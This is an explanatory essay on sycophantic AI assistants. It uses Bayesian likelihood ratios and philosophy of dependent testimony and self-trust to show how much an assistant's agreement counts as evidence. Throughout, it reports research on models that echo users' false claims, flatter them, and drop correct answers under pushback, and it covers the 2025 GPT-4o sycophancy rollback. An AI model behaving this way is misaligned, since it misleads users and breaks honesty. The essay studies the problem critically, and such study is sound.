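# When relying on a sycophantic assistant amounts to trusting oneself

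## Sycophantic assistants and what makes something evidence

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Its developer has then trained it further to be useful in conversation. People use assistants to learn new facts and to check opinions they already hold. Suppose a user writes that films seem to be getting longer and asks whether that is right. The assistant agrees and adds a plausible reason or two.

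If the reply had come from a friend who follows cinema closely, the user should probably now be more confident about films. The same reply from an assistant is harder to interpret. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) uses much the same example and points out that a user who asks whether films are getting shorter is likely to receive an affirming answer too. An assistant that would have confirmed either view has not told the user much about films. One can calculate how much it has told them, given some idea of how its answers vary with the facts and with the person asking.

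### What sycophancy is

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to fit its answers to the user's views or wishes at the cost of accuracy or sound judgement. The user's stance, a term used in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), is the view on a question that the user states or implies before the assistant answers. One of the paper's examples is a question about why so-called experts lie about climate change, which makes the user's view clear without stating it. The assistant's neutral answer is the one it gives when it has no sign of the user's stance. Most tests for sycophancy compare the neutral answer with the answer to the same question when a stance is added.

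Users are often right, and an assistant that refused to say so would be useless. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) set three conditions: the user gives a cue, the answer shifts towards it, and the shift reduces accuracy, weakens independent reasoning or prevents a correction that was due. To check the last condition, they ask whether a knowledgeable, honest adviser would have said something materially different.

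That is a sensible way to judge a single reply, but it can miss a tendency. An assistant that repeats whatever the user believes gives a correct answer every time the user is right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wrongly believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and an assistant that calls the user brilliant and agrees. Had the user written 6, the same habit would have produced a correct answer. In the early layers of the models studied, the internal patterns for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost identical, but by about the 25th layer they were nearly unrelated. The user can't see this difference, because the assistant's reply shows only that it agrees.

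Researchers also use "sycophancy" for behaviour other than agreement about facts. One example is praise of a person or their work. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Praise* that this is separate from agreement, since an assistant can flatter someone while contradicting them, or agree without praising them. Whether praise is excessive depends on who receives it and for what. It is fine to congratulate a five-year-old on a sum, but odd to congratulate an engineer on the same one. Another example is giving way under pushback, where the assistant drops a correct answer after the user objects without giving a reason.

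This section focuses on agreement about facts because it is the form of sycophancy most easily mistaken for evidence. Praise is mostly about the user rather than the claim. When an assistant gives way to an objection, the user can see it happen, because they have read the earlier answer and know that only an objection came between it and the new one. They have no earlier answer to compare if the assistant agrees straight away.

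### Where it comes from

Developers usually build an assistant in stages. Pre-training teaches the model to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers to requests. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that the reward model scores its answers highly. The best-known version of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The worry is that if people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model will learn to score agreement highly, and the assistant will learn to agree.

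Sharma, Tong and colleagues made the classic case for this account in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. The assistants praised arguments more when the user claimed to like them, abandoned correct answers when challenged, and repeated a user's misattribution of a famous poem they could otherwise attribute correctly. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were "really not sure", accuracy still fell by up to 27%. The researchers also analysed 15,000 human comparisons of answers and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. One company's reward model scored a persuasive endorsement of a misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher,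 but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia have since worked out the mathematics of the training step. In an idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the developer optimises, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. A model might, for example, endorse a certain user mistake in 20% of its answers and correct it in the rest. If endorsements earn one unit more reward than corrections and β is 1, training multiplies the ratio of endorsements to corrections by about 2.7, and the share of endorsements rises from 20% to about 40%. If corrections earn the extra unit instead, the share falls to about 8%. If the model never endorsed the mistake before training, the share stays at zero.

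Approval training can evidently make sycophancy more or less common, depending on which answers the reward favors on each prompt. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts containing a user's error. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

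Preference training also doesn't fully explain sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues had already noticed that sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured it in three small open models after each stage of training, using three different tests. After supervised fine-tuning, and before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. However, larger models that had themselves gone through preference training wrote a sizable part of the fine-tuning examples, so human approval may have influenced the smaller models indirectly.

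Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain a good part of the disagreement by separating a model's shift towards an answer named in the prompt from its giving way when a user objects. Models with only pre-training already shifted towards the named answer, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable stranger. Listing an option without endorsing it produced at least half the effect of a professor's recommendation. But when a user objected without giving a reason or an alternative, the models with only pre-training largely kept their answers, while every model with further training gave way more often. Most of the models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they were answering multiple-choice questions.

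If some deference to the user is deference to whatever appears in the prompt, it should persist when there is nobody to please. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on four frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They told each model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader of factual accuracy would. The user's false claim distorted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

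People reward agreement more selectively than the simple story suggests. In the human comparisons that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, people more often preferred the more agreeable answer, but the margin ranged from 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points across datasets and was often largest where the user had a valid point. Even a well-founded preference could do harm, though. If most users in the data are right, a reward model may learn to favor agreement even though people chose those answers for being correct.

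Approval training is therefore best regarded as one cause among several, often amplifying something already there, though its effect can still be powerful. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company's standard tests looked good, none of them tracked sycophancy specifically, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's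 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

An answer may lean towards the user's view about films because the model is trying to please the user or because it gives weight to any claim in the prompt. The answer depends on the user just as much in either case.

### How evidence changes a probability

A piece of information is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic, and the arithmetic is simplest with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, and a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. The rule is then:

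odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

A kitchen smoke alarm can serve as an example, with invented numbers. There is a fire on 1 evening in 100, so the odds of a fire are 1 to 99 before we know whether the alarm has sounded. The alarm sounds on 90% of evenings with a fire and on 5% of evenings without one, usually because of toast. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 90% ÷ 5% = 18. When the alarm sounds, the odds of a fire are multiplied by 18, which makes them 18 to 99. The probability of a fire is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which is 18 ÷ 117, or about 15%.

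Counting evenings gives the same result. Out of 10,000 evenings, 100 have a fire, and the alarm sounds on 90 of them. The other 9,900 have no fire, and the alarm sounds on 495 of those. So there is a fire on 90 of the 585 evenings with an alarm, or about 15%. The alarm has made a fire some fifteen times more probable, but toast is still the more likely cause. People often miss one of these two facts because they forget how unlikely a fire was to begin with.

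Silence is also evidence. The alarm stays silent on 10% of evenings with a fire and 95% of evenings without one, a ratio of about 0.105, so silence lowers the probability of a fire from 1% to about 0.1%.

Now suppose the alarm is broken and sounds every evening, whether or not there is a fire. The likelihood ratio is 100% divided by 100%, or 1, so the odds of a fire stay at 1 to 99 after it sounds. The alarm never misses a fire, but nobody learns anything from hearing it. Making it louder or adding a second alarm with the same fault would not help.

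The same calculation works when the evidence is the assistant's agreement. Suppose the user is 60% confident that films are getting longer, which is odds of 3 to 2. If the assistant agrees with such a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 4, the odds become 12 to 2, and the user should be about 86% confident. If it agrees every time, the ratio is 1 and the user should stay at 60%, however fluent the reply. Most real assistants fall between these two. One that agrees with 95% of true claims and 85% of false ones has a ratio of about 1.12, which raises the user's confidence from 60% to about 63%.

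The two percentages matter only in relation to each other. Agreeing with 95% of true claims makes an assistant dependable only if it agrees with false ones much less often, and a user who only ever sees it agree has no direct way to learn the second rate.

### Accurate, independent, agreeable

People conflate three properties of an assistant when they say it gives good answers. It is accurate if its answers are usually true. It is independent of the user if its answer would be the same whatever stance the user had shown. It is agreeable if it is warm and tactful, and perhaps offers some praise. An assistant can have any one of these properties without the other two.

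An assistant can be accurate without its agreement being evidence. Suppose an assistant replies to an experienced tax accountant in a curt word or two and always endorses what the accountant has just written. Because the accountant is right 95% of the time, so is the assistant, and it would score well in an audit of its answers. But it agrees with 100% of the accountant's claims, whether they are correct or mistaken, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and its agreement should not change the accountant's confidence at all.

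Independence alone does not make an answer evidence. Suppose a user asks whether an obscure village had a railway station in 1870, and the assistant, which has no information, gives a flat yes or no at random. Neither the user's stance nor the village's history influences the answer. The assistant agrees with true claims half the time and with false claims half the time, so the ratio is again 1.

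Real models show a milder version of this. In their work on updating, Shapira and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5, even though on half of the questions the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was correct. A model can therefore resist its user's suggestions because it resists most suggestions, including correct ones.

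An assistant that is merely agreeable calls someone brilliant for working out that 18 − 12 = 5. Its answer is pleasant in tone, but false and copied from the user. A warm tone does not make an assistant's agreement weaker evidence, however. If an assistant agrees with 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4 whether its tone is warm or cold.

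## When a second opinion adds evidence to the first

Someone who doubts a story in the morning paper can't settle the matter by buying more copies of it. The extra copies are as accurate as the first, but they would carry the same story whether it was true or false. The comparison is from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, and *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations* presents it with the point it illustrates, that a justification has to appeal to something independent. Similarly, a mental image of a timetable can't confirm someone's memory of the timetable if they have no way to test the image.

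An assistant that only repeats the user's opinion adds no evidence for it. Most assistants' answers are partly repetition and partly independent, so it helps to know how much evidence their agreement adds. Philosophers have worked this out for human experts.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree, and whether it should matter how many other experts take each side. Counting experts can mislead even if each is at least somewhat reliable. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, for no other reason. Each follower is as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, so a rule that gives some weight to anyone who does better than chance would make the guru's view more credible with every new convert. Similarly, a person who hears a rumour from four people has not gained four reasons to believe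 it if all four accepted it uncritically from the same source.

### Goldman's derivation

Goldman shows what goes wrong by calculating two likelihood ratios, one for the guru's opinion alone and one for the guru's and a follower's together. Let H be the claim, X the guru and Y the follower. X(H) means that X believes H, and P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. A listener who learns only the guru's opinion should multiply their odds by:

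P(X(H) | H) ÷ P(X(H) | not-H)

A listener who learns both opinions should multiply their odds by:

P(X(H) and Y(H) | H) ÷ P(X(H) and Y(H) | not-H)

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one of them, multiplied by the probability of the other given that one. The ratio for both opinions is therefore the guru's ratio multiplied by a further factor:

P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) ÷ P(Y(H) | X(H) and not-H)

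The follower adds only this factor, which compares how often the follower shares the guru's belief when it is true with how often the follower shares it when it is false.

Suppose the guru believes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, a ratio of 4. (The argument works for any numbers.) A blind follower shares 100% of the guru's true beliefs and 100% of the false ones, so the follower's agreement multiplies the ratio by 1. The combined ratio is still 4, even with a thousand blind followers.

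Suppose the follower is inattentive and picks up only 40% of the guru's beliefs, whether true or false. Both then believe a true claim 32% of the time (40% of 80%) and a false claim 8% of the time (40% of 20%). The ratio is still 4, the same as for the guru alone, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence, even though the listener couldn't have been sure the follower would agree. Goldman calls such a follower a non-discriminating reflector of the guru, someone who is as likely to share the guru's opinion when it is false as when it is true. Treating the follower's opinion as a further reason would be counting the same evidence twice.

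The follower's agreement adds evidence only if they are more likely to share the guru's belief when it is true than when it is false. If they share 90% of the true beliefs and 30% of the false ones, their factor is 3 and the combined ratio rises from 4 to 12. Goldman describes two ways this could happen. The follower might form the belief independently of the guru, like a separate eyewitness to the same event. Or they might listen to the guru's reasons, think of objections the guru never considered, and agree only after answering them. In both cases, they have some chance of noticing an error the guru missed.

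A second opinion can add evidence without being unrelated to the first. Two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two-thirds of the time, because both tend to find the truth. The useful notion is conditional independence, which means that once the truth is fixed, learning one opinion does not change the probability of the other. Goldman's condition is weaker, and an opinion can meet it while depending heavily on someone else's.

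### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but denies the general principle that a wholly dependent opinion adds no evidence. According to Alves and Posselt's reconstruction in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Coady thinks Goldman should not hold the probabilities fixed. These probabilities measure how confident a listener ought to be, and a follower's agreement may give the listener a reason to revise them. For example, someone who repeats a weather forecast may know nothing about weather but still be a good judge of forecasters.

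Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, and a forecaster predicts rain. The listener can't tell whether the forecaster is a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time, and considers the two equally likely. The listener should then be 70% confident of rain. A neighbour who repeats all of a good forecaster's predictions and none of a guesser's now says it will rain. The listener can infer that the forecaster is good, and should become 90% confident of rain.

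The neighbour has no evidence about the rain except the forecast, yet their opinion has greatly raised the listener's confidence in it. So Coady is right that a person can depend entirely on someone else and still add evidence. But the case doesn't contradict Goldman's equation. True forecasts are more likely than false ones to come from good forecasters. From the listener's point of view, the neighbour had a 64% chance of repeating a true forecast and only a 17% chance of repeating a false one, so the neighbour's factor is almost 4. If the listener had already known that the forecaster was good, they would have started at 90% and the neighbour would have added nothing.

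In a review of Coady's *What to Believe Now*, Alexandra (2014) finds this reply to Goldman persuasive and applies it to climate change. Even if most climate scientists had taken their view from a few colleagues, they are well placed to judge which colleagues to believe, so a layperson has reason to side with them. Alexandra is less convinced by Coady's similar defence of rumour. Coady argues that people tend not to pass on rumours they find implausible, so a rumour that has spread widely has survived many checks. Alexandra answers that people often judge plausibility by beliefs they already share, and those beliefs may be false. The medieval blood libel against Jews, for example, spread among people who were disposed to accept it. Workplace rumours, by contrast, tended to be accurate in the research Alexandra cites. People at work often have a stake in whether a rumour is true, some of their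 colleagues know the facts, and they learn whom not to trust. The number of people who have passed on a claim is informative only if they would have been more likely to stop it if it were false.

In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett answers a related objection from Jennifer Lackey. In Barnett's example, someone cheating in a logic exam looks at the answers of three equally good students. Anna has written one answer, and Beth and Chad have written the opposite. That looks like two against one, until the cheat remembers seeing Chad copy from Beth.

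In Lackey's view, how much Chad's opinion counts depends on how he copied Beth's. If he checked her working, or at least considered whether she was reliable before trusting her, Lackey calls his dependence autonomous and holds that his opinion still counts for something. If he would have copied anything from anyone, his opinion counts for nothing. But Lackey thinks this has a simpler explanation than dependence: Chad formed his belief irrationally and so isn't Beth's equal as a judge of the question. On this view, we don't need a special rule for discounting dependent opinions among competent people.

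Barnett's best reply is a case in which everyone is competent and nobody copies. Dawn tells the sex of a chicken from its head movements. Millions of other people, who may never have met, tell it from the chicken's strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. A chicken walks past, and Dawn judges it female while the millions judge it male. An onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions have in effect reported one test result millions of times. If Dawn were absent, the onlooker should be 90% confident that the chicken was male, whether one person or a million had said so.

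### Could the agreement have been predicted?

Barnett concludes that the history of an opinion matters less than whether one could have predicted it. One opinion is completely dependent on another if someone who knew the set-up and the second opinion could be certain in advance what the first would be. The dependent opinion then adds no evidence to the other.

The test explains most versions of the exam case. If Chad copies Beth blindly, or double-checks her answer but never changes it, the cheat can predict his answer from hers, so it adds no evidence. But suppose Chad corrects half of Beth's mistakes and never changes a correct answer. Beth is right five times in six, so she gets 10 out of 12 questions right on average, and Chad corrects one of her 2 mistakes. They agree on the other 11 answers, of which 10 are right, so their agreement raises the cheat's confidence in Beth's answer from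 83% to 91%.

Checking the source works in a similar way. If the cheat doesn't know what Chad concluded about Beth, his agreement provides evidence by showing that he found her reliable. If the cheat already knows, his agreement adds no further evidence. Barnett points out that Chad's good opinion of Beth would have been equally strong evidence if he had fallen ill and missed the exam.

Noisy copying is harder to handle with the test. Before each question, Chad rolls a die. He copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, and he is fairly reliable, with about 72% of his answers right. Yet for anyone who has seen Beth's answer, Chad's adds information only about the die, not about the question. Barnett accepts this and explains the case as a mixture of dependence and irrelevant noise. Goldman's comparison covers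 it without that addition. Chad agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong, so his factor is 1.

Barnett also notes that this works in only one direction. The cheat learns nothing from Chad's answer once they have Beth's, but someone who had seen only Chad's could still learn from Beth's, just as an original document can be useful to someone who has a photocopy. A user who consults a sycophantic assistant already knows the opinion it repeats, but a stranger who read only the assistant's reply could learn from it what the user thought.

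Predictable disagreement is no more informative than predictable agreement. Suppose Chad is a contrarian who always writes the opposite of Beth's answer. His opinion again follows from hers with certainty, so his disagreement should not worry her. But a milder contrarian can be very useful. Barnett imagines that Beth and Chad are each right five times in six but disagree as often as those success rates allow. They then agree on two-thirds of questions and are right whenever they agree. If their errors were independent, their agreement would justify about 96% confidence. Here it justifies certainty, because they are never both wrong about the same question. Real people could come close to this if their strengths lay in different areas.

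Coady and Lackey have therefore refuted the simple rule that a person who gets an opinion from someone else adds no evidence for it. They haven't refuted Goldman's comparison, as long as its probabilities reflect everything the listener is unsure about, including the original source's reliability. Barnett's test is a useful shortcut when the second opinion was certain to agree with the first. Otherwise, the listener has to ask how much more likely the agreement was if the first opinion was true than if it was false.

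### An assistant that sometimes echoes

Here the user's own opinion takes the place of the guru's, and the assistant may be the follower. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén describes a doctor who, when asked for a second opinion, sets aside a colleague's diagnosis and reports only what the symptoms and test results suggest. The doctor might give the colleague's view some weight in an overall judgment, but the patient has already heard that view and wants to know what the evidence suggests without it. An assistant's neutral answer serves the same purpose for the user.

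Suppose a user answers yes/no questions and is right 70% of the time. The assistant's own judgement, which it gives in its neutral answers, is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the user's. But the user states a view before asking, and the assistant sometimes repeats that view whether or not it is true. These answers are echoes, and the echo rate is the share of answers that are echoes. The remaining answers give the assistant's own judgement.

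At an echo rate of 0, the assistant agrees with the user 90% of the time when the user is right and 10% of the time when the user is wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 9. The user starts with odds of 7 to 3 of being right, and the assistant's agreement raises them to 63 to 3, a probability of 95.5%.

At an echo rate of 0.6, the assistant gives its own judgement 40% of the time. If the user is right, it agrees in all of the echoes and in 90% of the other answers, so the probability of agreement is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. If the user is wrong, it agrees in only 10% of the other answers, so the probability is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. The likelihood ratio is 0.96 ÷ 0.64 = 1.5, so agreement raises the probability that the user is right only from 70% to 77.8%.

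An assistant with an echo rate of 1 is a non-discriminating reflector of the user, meaning that it agrees whether the user is right or wrong. Its agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a user who was 70% confident before asking should stay at 70%.

Unlike agreement, disagreement is equally strong evidence at every echo rate below 1, the rate at which the assistant never disagrees. At an echo rate of 0, the assistant disagrees with 10% of the user's correct answers and 90% of the mistaken ones, a ratio of 1/9. At 0.6, it disagrees with 4% of the correct answers and 36% of the mistaken ones, which is again 1/9. In both cases, disagreement lowers the probability that the user is right from 70% to about 21%.

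| Echo rate | Agrees when the user is right | Agrees when the user is wrong | Ratio for agreement | User's confidence after agreement | User's confidence after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 9 | 95.5% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 28% | 3.3 | 88.5% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 94% | 46% | 2.0 | 82.7% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 96% | 64% | 1.5 | 77.8% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 82% | 1.2 | 73.6% | 21% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 70% | never happens |

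A sycophantic assistant sometimes just repeats the user's opinion, so when it agrees, the user can't tell whether they are reading its own judgement or their own opinion again. When it disagrees, they know it isn't repeating them, so they can give the disagreement the full weight of the assistant's judgement. Similarly, a fault might make a smoke alarm sound on some evenings whether or not there is a fire. The sound is then weaker evidence of a fire, but silence is as strong a sign as before that there isn't one, because the alarm is silent only on evenings when the fault has not occurred.

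Even a little echoing makes the assistant's agreement much weaker evidence. An echo rate of 0.2 cuts the ratio for agreement from 9 to about 3.3, because the assistant agrees with 28% of the user's mistakes rather than 10%. Its agreement with correct answers hardly changes, since it already agreed with most of them.

The user also gets fewer warnings, though each one is still equally strong evidence of a mistake. Suppose they ask 1,000 questions and are wrong about 300. An assistant that never echoes objects to 270 of those mistakes. At an echo rate of 0.6, it objects to 108, or 40% as many, and endorses the other 192.

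The assistant's accuracy is a misleading guide to how much its agreement should raise the user's confidence. At an echo rate of 0.6, its answers to this user are right 78% of the time, which is better than the user manages alone. A user who treated it as a separate adviser with 78% accuracy would multiply their odds by 78/22 whenever it agreed and arrive at about 89% confidence. The correct figure is 77.8%. The higher figure counts the user's own accuracy twice, because much of the assistant's accuracy with this user comes from repeating the user's answers.

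### What the example assumes

The example assumes that the assistant echoes correct and mistaken opinions equally often. Without this assumption, disagreement might not keep its ratio, for a reason Wright (2024) explains in *The Value of Independence between Experts*. Dellsén offers a proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is more reliable, other things being equal. Wright points out that experts who influence one another agree more often in general, but that dependence alone does not determine whether they agree more on truths or on errors. Dellsén's proof assumes that more and less autonomous experts are equally likely to agree on a truth, so all of the extra agreement is on errors. Assuming instead that they are equally likely to agree on an error would reverse the result.

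In the illustration, the assistant echoes correct answers and mistakes at the same rate. Real assistants may echo them at different rates. Suppose one echoes 60% of the user's correct answers but only 30% of the mistakes, perhaps because some mistakes are too obvious to endorse. Its agreement then raises the chance that the user is right to about 86% instead of 78%, and its disagreement lowers it to 13% instead of 21%. If the assistant instead echoes 80% of the mistakes, perhaps because the user is most often wrong on topics where it defers most, both signals are weaker. Agreement raises the chance only to 73%, and disagreement lowers it only to 34%.

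The example also assumes that the assistant defers at random, so an echo is equally likely whether or not its own judgement would have been correct. An assistant that defers when it is unsure and keeps to its own judgement when it has good information will disagree mostly when it is right, so its disagreement should count for more than the figure of 1/9 implies.

The assumption that errors are independent is probably the least realistic. Goldman notes that people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties, even if they never influence each other. A user and an assistant may likewise have picked up the same popular misconception, so they can agree on a mistake without any echoing. Suppose the user gets 700 of the 1,000 questions right and the assistant 900, as before, but both are wrong on 90 questions rather than the 30 that independence would give. With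 no echoes, they agree on 780 answers, of which 690 are right, so agreement justifies 88.5% confidence rather than 95.5%. Disagreement becomes stronger evidence that the user is wrong, because the user is right in only 10 of the 220 cases where the two differ. Asking without revealing one's view prevents echoes but doesn't remove shared misconceptions.

A single echo rate is a simplification. Barnett stresses that dependence is a property of particular opinions, not of the people who hold them. In one of the exam cases, Beth writes her degree of confidence beside each answer. Chad copies her when she is at her most confident and otherwise works the problem out himself, so his agreement is useful only on the answers he worked out. An assistant that defers to users who sound sure, but answers independently when they sound doubtful, would behave the same way. An average echo rate would hide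 the fact that confident users, who most need a check, would be the least likely to get one.

Suppose a user gives an argument and the assistant says that it is convincing. Barnett considers the same situation between students, where Beth gives an argument and Chad accepts it. How much Chad's agreement adds depends on how likely he was to accept the argument if it was good and how likely if it was bad. If Beth is so charismatic that he would have accepted it either way, his agreement adds little evidence that it is good. A user can partly test an assistant for the same problem by giving it an argument that they know to be bad.

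Finally, the illustration leaves out any habit of disagreeing. Suppose an assistant never echoes the user but opposes them on 20% of questions regardless of the truth, and otherwise gives its own judgement. It disagrees with 28% of the user's correct answers and 92% of the mistaken ones. Its disagreement lowers the user's chance of being right only to about 42%, while its agreement keeps the full ratio of 9. A user who tells an assistant to argue against whatever they write is asking for a habit like this. The objections that follow deserve less weight, but if the assistant agrees anyway, the user has good reason to be more confident.

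## Self-trust, and when trust in an assistant is really self-trust

A user who consults an assistant that always echoes them is in effect consulting themselves a second time. People have to trust themselves about nearly everything. A traveller, for example, relies on their eyes to read a timetable and on their memory to recall it at the station, usually without checking either. Self-trust is this reliance on one's own faculties and opinions that doesn't rest on an independent check of them. The philosophers Richard Foley, Keith Lehrer and Linda Zagzebski have all defended it, so self-trust alone can't be what is wrong with trusting an echo.

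### Why everyone has to trust themselves

Foley argues in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001) that nobody can show their own faculties are reliable without relying on them. Someone who doubts their eyesight can visit an optician, but they then have to hear the result, remember it and work out what it means.

Some philosophers have tried to defend human reasoning without relying on self-trust. Some argue that a sceptic who doubts human reasoning undermines their own case by using reasoning to make it. Foley replies that the sceptic can assume for the sake of argument that our methods are reliable, then try to show that careful use of them produces evidence against them. Donald Davidson argued that our beliefs can't be mostly false because, in the simplest cases, a belief is about whatever causes it. But even if his argument is good, we would have to trust our own reasoning to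 accept it.

A person can hold opinions that survive their own most severe criticism. First Things' *Irrationality and Intellectual Flaws* quotes a passage in which Foley treats this as a form of rationality. Foley accepts that someone can achieve it and still be badly wrong. A brain in a vat could be rational in this sense even if nearly all its opinions were false.

Zagzebski (2013), in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, agrees that there is no non-circular proof that our faculties are reliable. People who trust themselves assume it anyway, and act as confidently as if they had the proof. But Zagzebski adds that a circular test is better than none, because many beliefs fail it. *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017) gives the example of a person who seems to remember turning off the sprinklers and then hears them come on. Both the memory and the hearing are the person's own,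 but the hearing is still a check because it can contradict the memory. Zagzebski calls such a clash dissonance and regards it as our way of detecting that something is wrong. An assistant that always echoes the user can never contradict them, so it doesn't provide even a circular test.

### Lehrer's keystone

Lehrer (1997) gives self-trust a larger role, as the keystone of reason and knowledge. The account begins by distinguishing between believing a claim and accepting it. To accept a claim is to evaluate it to get at the truth, which people often don't do with their beliefs. Engel (2012), in *Trust and the doxastic family*, explains the distinction with one of Lehrer's examples, in which a racist juror believes that a black defendant is guilty and yet accepts that he is innocent.

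Lehrer then argues roughly as follows. I accept a claim with the aim of truth. I am trustworthy in what I accept. So it is reasonable for me to accept the claim. A sceptic will ask what supports the second step. Lehrer answers that it supports itself, because "I am trustworthy in what I accept" is one of the things I accept and so applies to itself. Lehrer admits that this is a loop but thinks it is harmless.

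Engel objects that accepting one's own trustworthiness gives no reason to think that anything is true if it is a practical choice. If it is instead a response to signs that one is reliable, those signs provide the reason, and the principle is not the foundation. David (1991), in *On the Roles of Trustworthiness and Acceptance*, also denies that trusting one's own trustworthiness gives a person a reason for everything they accept.

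Even if Lehrer is right, the principle supports all of a person's accepted opinions equally, including the mistaken ones. It might entitle them to hold an opinion, but they can't become more confident in it by reminding themselves that they are trustworthy.

### From oneself to other people

Foley argues that self-trust commits a person to trusting others, because most of a person's beliefs came from other people, and the person could hardly be reliable unless those people were. Zagzebski finds a gap in this argument. Suppose a teacher has 1,000 beliefs, half of them false, but passes on only the 100 they are surest of, and 95 of those are true. The pupil may end up reliable even though the teacher isn't.

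Zagzebski prefers another of Foley's reasons, that other people have the same kinds of faculties as I do. If I trust mine without proof, consistency requires me to assume that theirs are reliable too. Someone who still relied only on their own faculties would be favouring them just for being their own, and would apparently care more about them than about the truth. Zagzebski extends this trust especially to conscientious people, meaning those who use their faculties as well as they can to get the truth.

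Foley, Lehrer and Zagzebski give self-trust different roles. Foley thinks we can't do without it but offers no assurance that it will succeed. Lehrer uses a person's own trustworthiness as a premise. Zagzebski holds that self-trust comes before any premise, because without it a person would have no grounds for treating anything as a reason.

Zagzebski also argues that self-trust can require a person to defer. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), Zagzebski counts someone as an authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. Their belief should then replace my own reasons on that question rather than simply being added to them. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Epistemic Authority*, the book that develops this view, notes that even thermometers and GPS systems can be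 authorities in this sense. An assistant could presumably be one too.

The rule of replacement helps a little when an assistant echoes its user. Take the user from the earlier example, who is right 70% of the time, and an assistant whose own judgement is right 90% of the time. If the assistant agrees and the user adds its verdict to their own opinion, they will be 95.5% confident. If they replace their opinion with the verdict, they will be 90% confident. If the assistant in fact echoes everything, the user should still be only 70% confident, so both figures are too high, but replacement reduces the error from 25.5 percentage points to 20.

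Replacement does much better if the user knows how accurate the assistant is with people who have revealed their views. At an echo rate of 1, that accuracy is only 70%, so replacement leaves the user's confidence unchanged. The assistant also fails Zagzebski's condition for authority, since following it is no more likely to lead to the truth than working alone. At an echo rate of 0.6, its accuracy is 78% and the correct confidence after agreement is 77.8%, so replacement is almost exactly right. When the assistant never echoes, replacement loses some evidence, because the user stops at 90% confidence instead of the correct 95.5%.

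### The argument in four steps

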